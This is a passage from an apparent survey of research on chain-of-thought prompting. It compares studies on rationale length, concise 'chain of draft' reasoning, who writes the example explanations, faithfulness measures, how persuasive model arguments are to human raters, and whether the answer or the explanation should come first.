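Their largest reported gain, 18 points on the MathQA dataset, overstates the effect of length. The baseline used hand-written examples that didn't come from MathQA, and switching to random MathQA examples was enough to gain 11 of the 18 points.

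A prompt with nine-step examples also contains more steps in total and more text. To separate these factors, Fu and colleagues tried 24 three-step examples, which have the same 72 steps in total as eight nine-step examples. Accuracy on 200 GSM8K validation problems was 51%, compared with 58.5% for the nine-step examples. It was also 51% when they kept eight examples and 72 steps but made each step about half as long. Eight examples chosen for their length in characters gave 57%, only three fewer correct answers than the nine-step examples. Problems with nine-step solutions are also harder, and seeing hard problems may have helped the model.

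Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, avoided this last difficulty by lengthening the rationales for the same questions. They had GPT-4 add steps that restated the question, commented on its key words, repeated the current state of the problem, wrote an equation or checked the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.7% to 70.1% with hand-written examples, and from 65.8% to 78.8% with examples whose rationales a model had written. When GPT-4 instead merged neighbouring sentences to shorten the rationales, accuracy fell to about the level the model reached without examples.

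Adding the instruction "you must think more steps" to "Let's think step by step" also raised GSM8K accuracy, from 64.1% to 76.1%, without any examples.

Jin and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that the length of the chain matters more than its accuracy. They reported results for each dataset at the number of steps that worked best for it, which favours the longer prompts. On a set of simple one-equation problems, the lengthened hand-written examples lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%. Added steps such as writing an equation or checking an answer also do more than lengthen the chain, even if they add no facts.

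Both results are specific to the models of their time. Fu and colleagues found that complex examples were no better than random ones on GSM8K for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Cheng and colleagues included complex examples in their 2025 tests and found that newer models mostly did as well with no examples.

### Five words per step

By 2025 chat models wrote long solutions by default, and researchers wanted shorter ones. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and wrote example rationales in that style. For a problem in which Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some away and has 12 left, the draft reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". They tested this prompt on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt that used the examples of Wei and colleagues. The last two rows give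 the results with the examples removed from both prompts.

| Task and model | Ordinary chain: accuracy | Tokens | Draft: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 95.4% | 205.1 | 91.1% | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, Claude | 95.8% | 190.0 | 91.4% | 39.8 |
| Dates, GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.7 | 88.1% | 30.2 |
| Dates, Claude | 87.0% | 172.5 | 89.7% | 31.3 |
| Sports, GPT-4o | 95.9% | 28.7 | 98.3% | 15.0 |
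| Sports, Claude | 93.2% | 189.4 | 97.3% | 14.3 |
| GSM8K without examples, GPT-4o | 94.8% | 278.4 | 84.4% | 76.4 |
| GSM8K without examples, Claude | 90.4% | 248.8 | 65.5% | 73.7 |

Drafts cut the output on GSM8K by about 80%, and GPT-4o's average response time fell from 4.2 seconds to 1.0. But GPT-4o's share of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9%. On the sports questions, drafts were shorter and more accurate.

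The sports results also show that a model may follow the length of its examples only loosely. After the same ordinary examples, GPT-4o wrote 28.7 tokens on average and Claude wrote 189.4. On GSM8K, both models wrote around 200 tokens, although the examples were short. One example, about planting trees, has 29 words including its answer. The test problems often need more steps than that example, but this probably explains only part of the difference. When the examples were drafts and the instruction also asked for drafts, both models wrote about 15 tokens on the sports questions.

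The instruction was much less effective without examples. The drafts on GSM8K were almost twice as long, and Claude's accuracy dropped to 65.5%. That was only 3.6 points higher than when it answered with no reasoning, although it used over 70 tokens on the draft. Xu and colleagues suspect that such drafts are rare in training data and that a model therefore needs to see some before it can write useful ones.

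Drafts also demand more of the model, which has to turn the story into calculations without first writing it out. In 2022, examples with only equations did not help PaLM-62B. Small models from 2024 did gain from drafts, but less than from ordinary chains. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 7.2% of GSM8K problems with answers alone, 43.1% with drafts and 59.1% with ordinary chains.

*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the draft instruction without examples on six open-weight models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 64.8% on GSM8K, and from 75.0% to 14.8% on 500 harder problems from MATH. The larger models lost less on GSM8K, but even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 55.4% on the MATH problems.

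They then gave Qwen2.5-7B between one and 12 examples. Its drafts stayed very short, and more examples hardly improved their accuracy on GSM8K. The researchers concluded that the draft method mainly teaches a model the surface pattern "be short". However, they used the same examples for every method, and these were ordinary solutions with numbered steps, not drafts, so the experiment doesn't test the prompt Xu and colleagues recommend. It does suggest that an explicit instruction can override the examples when the two conflict on length.

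### Length control in reasoning models

Reasoning models write far more, often thousands of tokens per problem, and respond unevenly to requests for brevity. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEER*, asked seven of them to reason "as concisely as possible" while writing Python programs. On the HumanEval benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cut its reasoning by 50.5%, Qwen3-8B by 30.9% and QwQ-32B by 5.4%. On another benchmark, one model cut its reasoning by only 0.2%. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.6 to +4.9 points, with no consistent direction. The researchers note that gpt-oss-20b has a built-in control for the length of its reasoning, which may make it more responsive to such requests. When a model has such a control, it is the obvious thing to try first.

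Numerical limits can work better than a general request if they are realistic. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that estimates a token budget for each question. The method shortened chains of thought on math tasks by about two-thirds with small losses in accuracy, but budgets that were too tight were counterproductive. Xu and colleagues mention the same problem, noting that a model given an impractical budget may write far more than the budget allows.

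*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a large benefit from word limits. Large models had to answer math problems in under 50 words and reading questions in under ten. Their median output fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points. But Hakim measured this only on 115 problems, chosen from 1,485 because small models had beaten large ones on them. Scores that start unusually low tend to rise when the prompt changes, so the result is weak evidence about the other 1,370 problems.

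There is less evidence on using examples to set the length of a reasoning trace. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave short solved examples to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Many of the correct solutions on MATH then had about 100 tokens of thinking, which the researchers attribute to imitation of the examples. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, five examples cut the 32-billion-parameter model's second thoughts (phrases such as "Wait") from an average of 414 per problem to 2.6. Its accuracy rose from 10.0% without examples to 43.3% with five and 56.7% with one.

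The starting average of 414 second thoughts was probably abnormal, since it looks like the model was stuck in a loop. Ge and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable next token, and reasoning models are especially prone to repeating themselves endlessly in this setting, according to Huang, Liu and colleagues. "Let's think step by step" alone reduced the average to 7.8, so the examples may have helped by breaking the loop, regardless of their length.

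Prompt text other than examples can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared problems posed alone with the same problems accompanied by extra context. With the extra context, models including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens and did somewhat worse on olympiad-level mathematics. Shorter reasoning after adding examples therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is copying their length. A prompt with unrelated text of the same length as the examples would be a useful control.

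Lengthening a model's reasoning by example requires long prompts. The reasoning traces that *From Harm to Help* used as examples for AIME 2025 averaged 6,142 tokens, and the longest had 13,813. The researchers gave the model only one example per question, partly because long prompts may confuse it.

An instruction about style can also have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a ten-line prompt instructing it to consider the situation and the task first, the model correctly answered "drive" in all 20 trials. When the same method was part of a product's prompt of over 60 lines, which included word-count guidelines and the instruction "Lead with specifics", the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In one case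 it first advised walking, then wrote reasoning that recognised the car had to be there. The test used a single question and the two prompts differed in many ways, but a request to be brief and get to the point could easily lead a model to state its conclusion before reasoning.

### How much a reader can check

Jin and colleagues measured only accuracy, while Fu and colleagues also counted the steps in the output. Most of the later studies measured accuracy and token counts, and Xu and colleagues also timed the responses. None of these studies asked people to find mistakes in rationales of different lengths. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes the closest test, a benchmark called DeltaBench that measures whether models can find errors in long chains of thought.

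Accuracy and output length are poor substitutes for such a test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the draft instruction cut Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 286 tokens to 7.6, while accuracy rose slightly, from 80.0% to 82.5%. But the outputs contained almost no explanation to check, because a required line such as "Final Answer: B" takes up most of 7.6 tokens.

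Arithmetic drafts are easier to check because a reader can redo each sum and match its numbers to the question. The café draft doesn't state that 42 is the number of unbroken cups, but "6 broken: 42 left" would add this in four words. A draft about an everyday judgement has no sums to redo, so it has to include the fact that supports the answer, which may take a full sentence.

Extra length helps only if it adds something to check. One sample output in Jin and colleagues' paper answers a question about whether a coin is still heads up after Jen and Giselle flip it and Jeff and Noel don't. The rationale repeats the coin's state after every step, but it describes Rachel, Alisa, Fanny and Jeffery, none of whom flips the coin. Its answer, "yes", is correct because Jen's and Giselle's flips cancel out. Unless the paper printed the wrong output, the model gave a long, orderly explanation of a different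 problem. A reader could catch this by comparing the names, but the repetition makes the rationale look more careful than it is.

A reasoning model's trace may contain plenty to check but be too long to read. Huang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o condense traces while keeping the main steps. For most models, the condensed traces had less than 10% of the original tokens, usually 150 to 230. A person can read that much, but the condensed trace is another model's summary, and the researchers caution that it may not work like the original.

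Full sentences with one step each are a sensible starting point for explanations that people will read. To reduce cost, the author can shorten the examples and the instruction together, then compare accuracy and output length on the same questions. Length can also affect scores on tests of faithfulness, since a longer explanation has more room to mention whatever influenced the answer.

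## Choosing who writes the example explanations, and judging how convincing the results are

A user can write the explanations for a prompt, take them from a dataset, or have a model write them. That model can be the one that will answer the new question or a different one. Researchers have compared these options by asking people how convincing the resulting explanations are and by counting correct answers. An explanation can be convincing and accompany a correct answer without being faithful.

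### Careful writers and crowdworkers

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, tested whether better example explanations lead a model to write better ones. They used the original GPT-3, a base model, on SNLI and CommonsenseQA. Crowdworkers had already explained items from both datasets. The SNLI explanations come from e-SNLI. CommonsenseQA has two sets of explanations: CoS-E, which contains many ungrammatical ones, and the later ECQA, which also includes arguments against the wrong options.

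The researchers wrote their own explanations for 115 training items. For each test item, they drew a new set of 8 to 24 examples and had GPT-3 explain the correct answer. They ran this once with the crowdworkers' explanations in the prompt and once with their own.

The researchers' explanations could be very different from the crowdworkers'. One CommonsenseQA item describes apples falling from a tree and asks what this is an example of. The correct answer is "math problem". The CoS-E explanation reads "webmath is designed to help you solve", while the researchers wrote that a math problem usually requires an operation such as subtraction. In an SNLI pair, a person jumps a horse over a broken-down aeroplane, and the second sentence adds that the person is training for a competition. The crowdworker wrote "the person is not necessarily training his horse". The researchers explained in 38 words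 that the jump might be for training but might also be for pleasure.

Three raters then compared the two outputs for each of 250 test items. The table shows which output they preferred.

| Source of the crowdworkers' examples | Output after crowdworkers' examples | Tie | Output after researchers' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 6.9% | 13.5% | 79.6% |
| ECQA | 15.9% | 9.5% | 74.7% |
| e-SNLI | 30.8% | 26.8% | 42.4% |

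The difference was largest for CoS-E, the dataset with the worst explanations. GPT-3 copied its flaws closely, including a recurring misspelled phrase, "rivers flow trough valleys".

The researchers' examples also led raters to prefer GPT-3's explanations to crowdworkers' more often. When the prompt used crowdworkers' examples, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to the one in the dataset 44.8% of the time for CoS-E, 34.4% for ECQA and 24.8% for e-SNLI. With the researchers' examples, these figures rose to 78.9%, 45.7% and 40.7%. For e-SNLI, raters still chose the crowdworker's explanation more often (49.6%).

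It is hard to tell which quality of the researchers' examples made the difference. Some were much longer than the crowdworkers', as in the horse example, and raters may have preferred longer explanations. Another problem with the ECQA comparison is that raters saw only the correct answer, so discussion of the other options, which ECQA examples encourage, would have seemed out of place. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased raters against the ECQA explanations themselves.

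Their own examples weren't perfect either. One contains the word "tradedy". Another explains why a red truck behind some horses contradicts the statement that the horses are becoming suspicious of someone's apples. The explanation is that the truck implies neither apples nor suspicion, which supports "neutral" better than "contradiction". The "contradiction" label came from the dataset, and no honest explanation would have supported it well. Someone choosing examples for a prompt can drop such an item.

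### Explaining an answer that the model did not choose

The prompt included the correct answers to the test questions, so GPT-3 only had to explain them. The researchers chose this setup because they had found in pilot studies that people tend to rate an explanation lower when they disagree with the answer. They also told raters to treat the given answer as correct. This made the ratings more comparable, but it limits the study to plausibility. The study can't test whether the explanations were faithful, because GPT-3 hadn't made a decision for them to reflect.

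Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer the same questions itself, and it got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI. They then compared how raters judged its explanations for the questions it had got right and for those it had got wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, average acceptability on CommonsenseQA was 0.5 for both groups. On SNLI it was −0.1 for the questions GPT-3 had got right and 0.1 for the others. GPT-3's explanations were about as convincing for answers it would not have chosen as for answers it would have chosen. The researchers concluded that people should not use such explanations in real applications until this is better understood.

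Raters were also fairly strict. Even with the researchers' examples in the prompt, the three raters unanimously accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% for SNLI. At least two of the three accepted 77.9% for CommonsenseQA and 51.0% for SNLI.

Many of the explanations were fluent but gave little information. When asked why a bladder is empty immediately after peeing, GPT-3 wrote that after peeing, the bladder is empty. Raters scored its explanations highly for grammar but found less new information in them than in those from ECQA and e-SNLI. Yet new information had almost no correlation with whether raters accepted an explanation (0.05), compared with 0.31 for grammar and 0.22 for whether the explanation supported the answer.

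The researchers also tried generating several explanations and keeping the best. When they sampled four more per question, at least one of the five received unanimous approval for 79.5% of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of SNLI items. They then trained a smaller model on raters' judgements to pick one of the five. Its picks received unanimous approval for 59.9% of CommonsenseQA items, compared with 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability and 30.6% for a random choice. A version that read only the explanations, without the questions or answers, reached 47.3%, so it is often possible to predict whether people will like an explanation without knowing what it explains.

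This method will produce more convincing explanations, which may be all that matters for a textbook or a help page. But it selects explanations only for approval, so if a model gives an answer for a bad reason, the method will favour the explanation that best hides that reason.

### Putting a number on plausibility

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, had models choose an answer as well as explain it. They tested an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with 28 to 45 examples in the prompt, and smaller models they trained on 48 examples. The tasks came from four datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE (where the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences) and SBIC (where it judges whether a social media post is offensive).

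For each explanation, three raters answered the question "Does the explanation justify the answer?" with "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The researchers averaged the three scores, then averaged over 360 explanations per dataset and multiplied by 100. For example, an explanation with one "yes" and two "weak no" ratings scores about 56.

GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6 across the four datasets and the human explanations averaged 76.3, so the human average is a better point of comparison for GPT-3 than 100. Both averages cover only questions that the model answered correctly, so they don't indicate how convincing its explanations are when its answers are wrong.

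The averages also hide large differences between kinds of answer:

| Answer to explain | GPT-3 | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, entailment | 27.1 | 63.5 |
| e-SNLI, neutral | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| e-SNLI, contradiction | 43.8 | 82.5 |
| SBIC, offensive | 52.6 | 64.9 |
| SBIC, not offensive | 92.7 | 94.7 |

Entailment is hard to explain because the second sentence often repeats part of the first. If children are smiling at a camera, there isn't much to add about why children are present. Inoffensive posts got near-perfect scores because Marasović and colleagues had given every such post the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", and the models learned to repeat it. Raters found it convincing, though it only restates the answer. Learning this one sentence would raise a model's average score, so it helps to report plausibility separately for each possible answer.

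Models that answered more accurately didn't necessarily give more plausible explanations. The largest of the trained models, with about 3 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly than GPT-3 on three of the four datasets. On ComVE, it got 89.0% right, compared with 74.0% for GPT-3, but its explanations scored lower for plausibility (33.4 versus 42.2).

Raters also disagreed with each other. On ECQA, their agreement about GPT-3's explanations was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When agreement is this low, a difference of a few points between two prompts means little. Such comparisons need several raters per explanation and should report how much the raters agreed.

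### Letting a model write the examples

Human explanations are expensive, and they aren't always the most useful ones to put in a prompt. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with and without them on Google's PaLM-540B. On e-SNLI, adding crowdworkers' explanations to the examples lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 81.0%. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, human-written explanations lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 87.8%. On GSM8K, they raised it from 17.9% to 56.5%.

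The Google team then had PaLM write up to 1,024 explanations for each example question, kept the ones that reached the correct answer, and replaced one human explanation in the prompt with one of these. Accuracy varied considerably with the explanation used, and the model's explanations often worked better than the human ones. The wording could be quite similar. To show that smiling children aren't frowning, a crowdworker had written that one cannot do both at the same time, and PaLM wrote "Smiling and waving is not frowning."

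Two of their other results better show how much the writer matters. The team put the human-written examples in 40 different orders and took PaLM's most common answer. They also made 40 prompts that each contained one explanation by PaLM. On e-SNLI, these mixed prompts scored 87.1%, against 84.2% for the reordered human examples. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they scored 66.5% against 62.1%, and replacing all the human explanations raised accuracy to 72.1%. But on most other tasks, including GSM8K, the difference was under two points in either direction.

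PaLM also copied the style of the examples. If every explanation in the prompt followed a pattern such as "The first... the second...", its own explanations tended to follow it too. The pattern carries over when a model writes the next set of examples, so a user who starts from a few human-written explanations should vary their form.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, made the most direct comparison of explanation writers so far. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024, on six benchmarks. Each prompt had six examples, drawn from questions the model had got wrong without examples. The explanations came from people (for the two benchmarks that include human-written explanations), from the model under test, from GPT-4o-mini or from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Every model that wrote explanations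 was given the correct answers.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and five runs. In SNARKS, the model picks which of two sentences is sarcastic. In Causal Judgement, it says how a typical person would answer a question about who or what caused an event. The last column is for a prompt with an instruction to think step by step but no examples.

| Benchmark | Examples without explanations | Human | Self-written | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
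|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| SNARKS | 58.7% | – | 55.6% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1% | – | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Causal Judgement | 61.9% | – | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.4% | – | 69.0% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 80.9% |

On ECQA and e-SNLI, the only benchmarks that allow a comparison with people, the best explanations improved accuracy by less than one point over examples without explanations, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Gains were large on SNARKS and the Boolean expressions, but the models also did far better on those tasks when they simply had to reason step by step. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from reasoning before answering, regardless of who wrote the examples.

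Dhaini and colleagues recommend explanations from an external model, or from people where available, as more reliable than self-written ones. However, GPT-4o-mini's results raise doubts about whether authorship is what matters. The study used GPT-4o-mini both as a model under test and as an external writer, so in two conditions it was given explanations that it had written itself. On SNARKS, it answered 51.2% of questions correctly with the "self-written" explanations and 80.5% with the "external" ones.

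The difference must come from how the researchers asked for the explanations and used them. The self-written explanations had three steps, while the external ones were only meant to be concise. In the final prompts with self-written examples, the researchers asked for the answer and then an explanation, but in a sample prompt with external examples, they asked for the explanation first. This could explain the result on SNARKS, but it can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in both conditions on the Boolean expressions (97.0% and 96.4%).

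The poor result for o3-mini on e-SNLI comes largely from Llama-3.3-70B, which got 43.5% right with o3-mini's explanations and 80.7% with human ones. The researchers had asked the external models for one sentence connecting each pair without hinting at the label. Human e-SNLI explanations usually reveal the label, and a sentence that doesn't may be worse at showing how to reach an answer. Accuracy also varied a lot between runs, so the particular examples may have mattered as much.

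All these figures measure accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues did not measure whether the models' explanations were faithful or whether people found them convincing. If GPT-4o-mini's examples raise accuracy on sarcasm by 20 points, that is a reason to use them for getting answers, but it is not evidence that the prompted model's explanation of why a sentence is sarcastic is true.

### Choosing examples by a faithfulness score

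They measured the faithfulness of the self-written explanations in the prompts and used the scores to choose among them. One measure averages three tests. The other, an edit test, has the model rewrite its explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer.

Choosing the six highest-scoring explanations instead of six random ones raised average accuracy by 1.0 point with the three-part score and by 0.9 with the edit test. Choosing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by 3.5 and 4.1 points, respectively. The details only weakly support concluding from these averages that faithful explanations make slightly better examples.

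The gain from the three-part score depends on one combination of model and benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 55.2% to 90.2%. Without that combination, accuracy falls by about half a point on average. Choosing explanations by the edit test produced a similar gain for that combination, but it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.7% to 8.2%. On the other five benchmarks, the explanations that did worst on the edit test raised average accuracy by 2.8 points over a random choice, more than those that did best.

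Choosing an explanation also means choosing the question it belongs to, so the researchers also tested the selected questions and answers without the explanations. When prompted with the GSM8K questions and answers chosen by the three-part score, Llama-3.3-70B got 88.4% right, only 1.8 points less than with the explanations included. Across all six benchmarks, choosing questions by the scores raised accuracy without explanations from 68.6% to 71.3% with one score and 71.1% with the other. These gains are larger than the gains with explanations, so the scores may have selected helpful questions more than helpful explanations.

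Dhaini and colleagues also classed each explanation as faithful or unfaithful by both measures, and the results differed for 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would. They advise against treating either measure as the truth, and warn that someone using a software package with only one of them would never see the conflict. A high score on one measure is therefore a weak reason for a prompt writer to keep an explanation.

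### Explanations attached to the wrong question

The researchers also swapped explanations between questions in the same benchmark, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. Compared with matched explanations, this lowered average accuracy by 10.2 points for GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.4 for o3-mini's, 5.2 for human ones and 3.8 for self-written ones. When they used explanations that external models had written for a different benchmark, such as explanations of Boolean expressions for math problems, accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

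One of their sample prompts pairs the expression `not not ( False and not False )` with the correct answer, false, but with an explanation that concludes it is true. After six such examples, GPT-4o-mini correctly worked out that `not ( True ) and ( True )` is false and gave a sound explanation. It seems to have taken the format from the examples and the logic from its training, as text-davinci-002 did when shown invalid reasoning in 2022.

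The effect of swapping explanations depended on the benchmark. On SNARKS, swapping self-written explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and on GSM8K swapping lowered it by only 2.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the writer. With human explanations, swapping lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on e-SNLI but barely changed it on ECQA (+0.2). The wording of e-SNLI explanations may account for this. A phrase like "not necessarily" points to "neutral", but after a swap it may appear next to "contradiction", so the model learns the wrong connection between reasons and labels from the prompt.

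Mismatches like these can easily arise when someone generates examples in bulk, sorts them in a spreadsheet or translates them. Checking that each explanation belongs to its question takes little time with six examples. Spelling errors and repeated phrases are worth fixing at the same time, since the model is likely to copy them. A model can write the first draft, but if people will read the output, the evidence from Wiegreffe and colleagues supports having a careful person rewrite the examples.

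### Readers who change their minds

When people rate an explanation, they usually see the answer too, and the explanation can change what they think of the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured this with 100 everyday questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the correct answer, and did the same for one wrong answer. They chose GPT-4o because people in a small preliminary test picked its arguments as the best and most believable more often than those of three other models.

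People then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), whereas raters in the earlier studies judged the explanation. The table shows the average change compared with ratings of the same answers without any argument.

| Answer and argument | Social IQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, argument for | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answer, argument against | −0.49 | −0.45 |
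| Correct answer, argument for | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Correct answer, argument against | −1.39 | −1.08 |

Arguments in favour of wrong answers made them seem more plausible, though their average score was still slightly below 3, the point on the scale labelled "plausible". Arguments against correct answers had the greatest effect. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share a bedroom. This describes a circumstance in which the answer would be wrong, but adds no fact about the person in the question.

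People rated correct answers lower after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes it sound doubtful. If someone argues that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, a reader may wonder what is wrong with it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change may also reflect differences between the groups of raters. But those differences can't explain why arguments for and against wrong answers moved the ratings in opposite directions.

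Longer arguments did not have noticeably more effect than shorter ones. So asking for brief explanations probably won't prevent them from swaying readers.

Using models as raters doesn't solve the problem either. When 17 models did the same task, arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by an average of 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. Unlike people, the models also rated correct answers higher after reading an argument for them. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others to arguments against an answer, perhaps because another OpenAI model had written the arguments.

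Using an explanation to check an answer is therefore risky, because a persuasive explanation makes a wrong answer harder to spot. Marasović and colleagues had a partial safeguard on three of their four datasets, where raters had to pick the correct answer before they could judge the explanations. This requirement was meant to ensure that raters understood the task, but people who check a model's answers could do something similar by writing down their own answer before reading the model's explanation.

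## Asking for the explanation before or after the answer

If the examples in a prompt put the answer first, the model writes its answer before any explanation, so the explanation can't influence the answer. Similarly, people can keep a model's explanation from influencing their own answer by writing that answer down before they read the explanation.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, who study models that drive cars and control robots, express the difference as probabilities. With $x$ for the input, $e$ for the explanation and $y$ for the answer, their formulas become

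$$\text{explanation first:}\quad p(e, y \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid e, x)$$

$$\text{answer first:}\quad p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid y, x)$$

The answer can depend on $e$ only in the first formula, and even there it can also depend directly on $x$. An explanation written before the answer may therefore merely justify an answer the model already favoured, while one written afterwards can still accurately describe what caused the answer.

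The worked examples are part of $x$ in both formulas, so explanations in the examples can change an answer even when the model writes its own explanation after the answer.

### Accuracy in both orders

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared both orders on three datasets. One was a synthetic dataset they built, in which each question comes with eight short statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asks, for example, who hangs out with a student. The others were e-SNLI and an adversarial version of HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two paragraphs and come with two misleading ones. Each prompt contained 16 examples for the synthetic dataset, six for HotpotQA and 32 for e-SNLI.

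They tested Meta's OPT-175B and three OpenAI models on 250 questions per dataset. The table gives accuracy averaged over three to five sets of examples.

| Task and model | No explanations | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, OPT | 40.5% | 29.6% | 40.2% |
| Synthetic, GPT-3 | 49.5% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| Synthetic, InstructGPT | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| Synthetic, text-davinci-002 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
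| HotpotQA, OPT | 49.7% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3 | 49.1% | 54.1% | 48.7% |
| HotpotQA, InstructGPT | 53.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| HotpotQA, text-davinci-002 | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| e-SNLI, OPT | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| e-SNLI, GPT-3 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| e-SNLI, InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| e-SNLI, text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

The better order depended on the task and the model. On HotpotQA, all four models improved only when the explanation came first. On e-SNLI, putting the explanation first lowered InstructGPT's score by 15 points, while putting the answer first raised it by 2.6. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, did best with the explanation first on all three tasks. Its 6.5-point gain on e-SNLI is uncertain because the standard deviation between sets of examples was 7.6 points.

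One e-SNLI output suggests how an explanation can lead a model to a wrong answer. The input described a dog running on grass, and the model had to judge whether a dog was playing outside. It explained that "a dog playing outside implies that the dog is playing outside" and then answered "true", although the correct label was "neutral". The explanation leaves out the first sentence of the pair, and "true" is the natural continuation of such an explanation.

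### Factuality and consistency

Ye and Durrett also checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning its statements are grounded in the input, and consistent, meaning the answer follows from it.

In one synthetic problem, the input included "Tiffany calls Nicholas", "Nicholas is a musician", "Matthew calls Richard" and "Richard is a governor". When asked who calls a governor, the model answered, "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." The explanation is nonfactual, because Nicholas is a musician, but it is consistent, because Tiffany would be the right answer if Nicholas were a governor. A reader would have to check the input to notice the error.

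The researchers could check the synthetic explanations with a program, because they all followed one template. These are the results for a single set of examples:

| Model and order | Correct answers | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
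| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| text-davinci-002, answer first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The last column counts the cases in which the explanation was factual and the answer right, or the explanation nonfactual and the answer wrong.

When the answer came first, the explanations matched the answers better but the input less well. This is likely because a model that has already named Tiffany then generates an explanation to support that answer, which the template makes easy to do by assigning the profession in the question to the person she calls. When the explanation comes first, the model can instead copy two true statements that answer a different question.

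This trade-off didn't appear on HotpotQA, where the researchers judged InstructGPT's explanations by hand. When the explanation came before the answer, 79.6% of explanations were factual and 91.2% were consistent, compared with 69.2% and 82.0% when it came after.

### An explanation that starts with the answer

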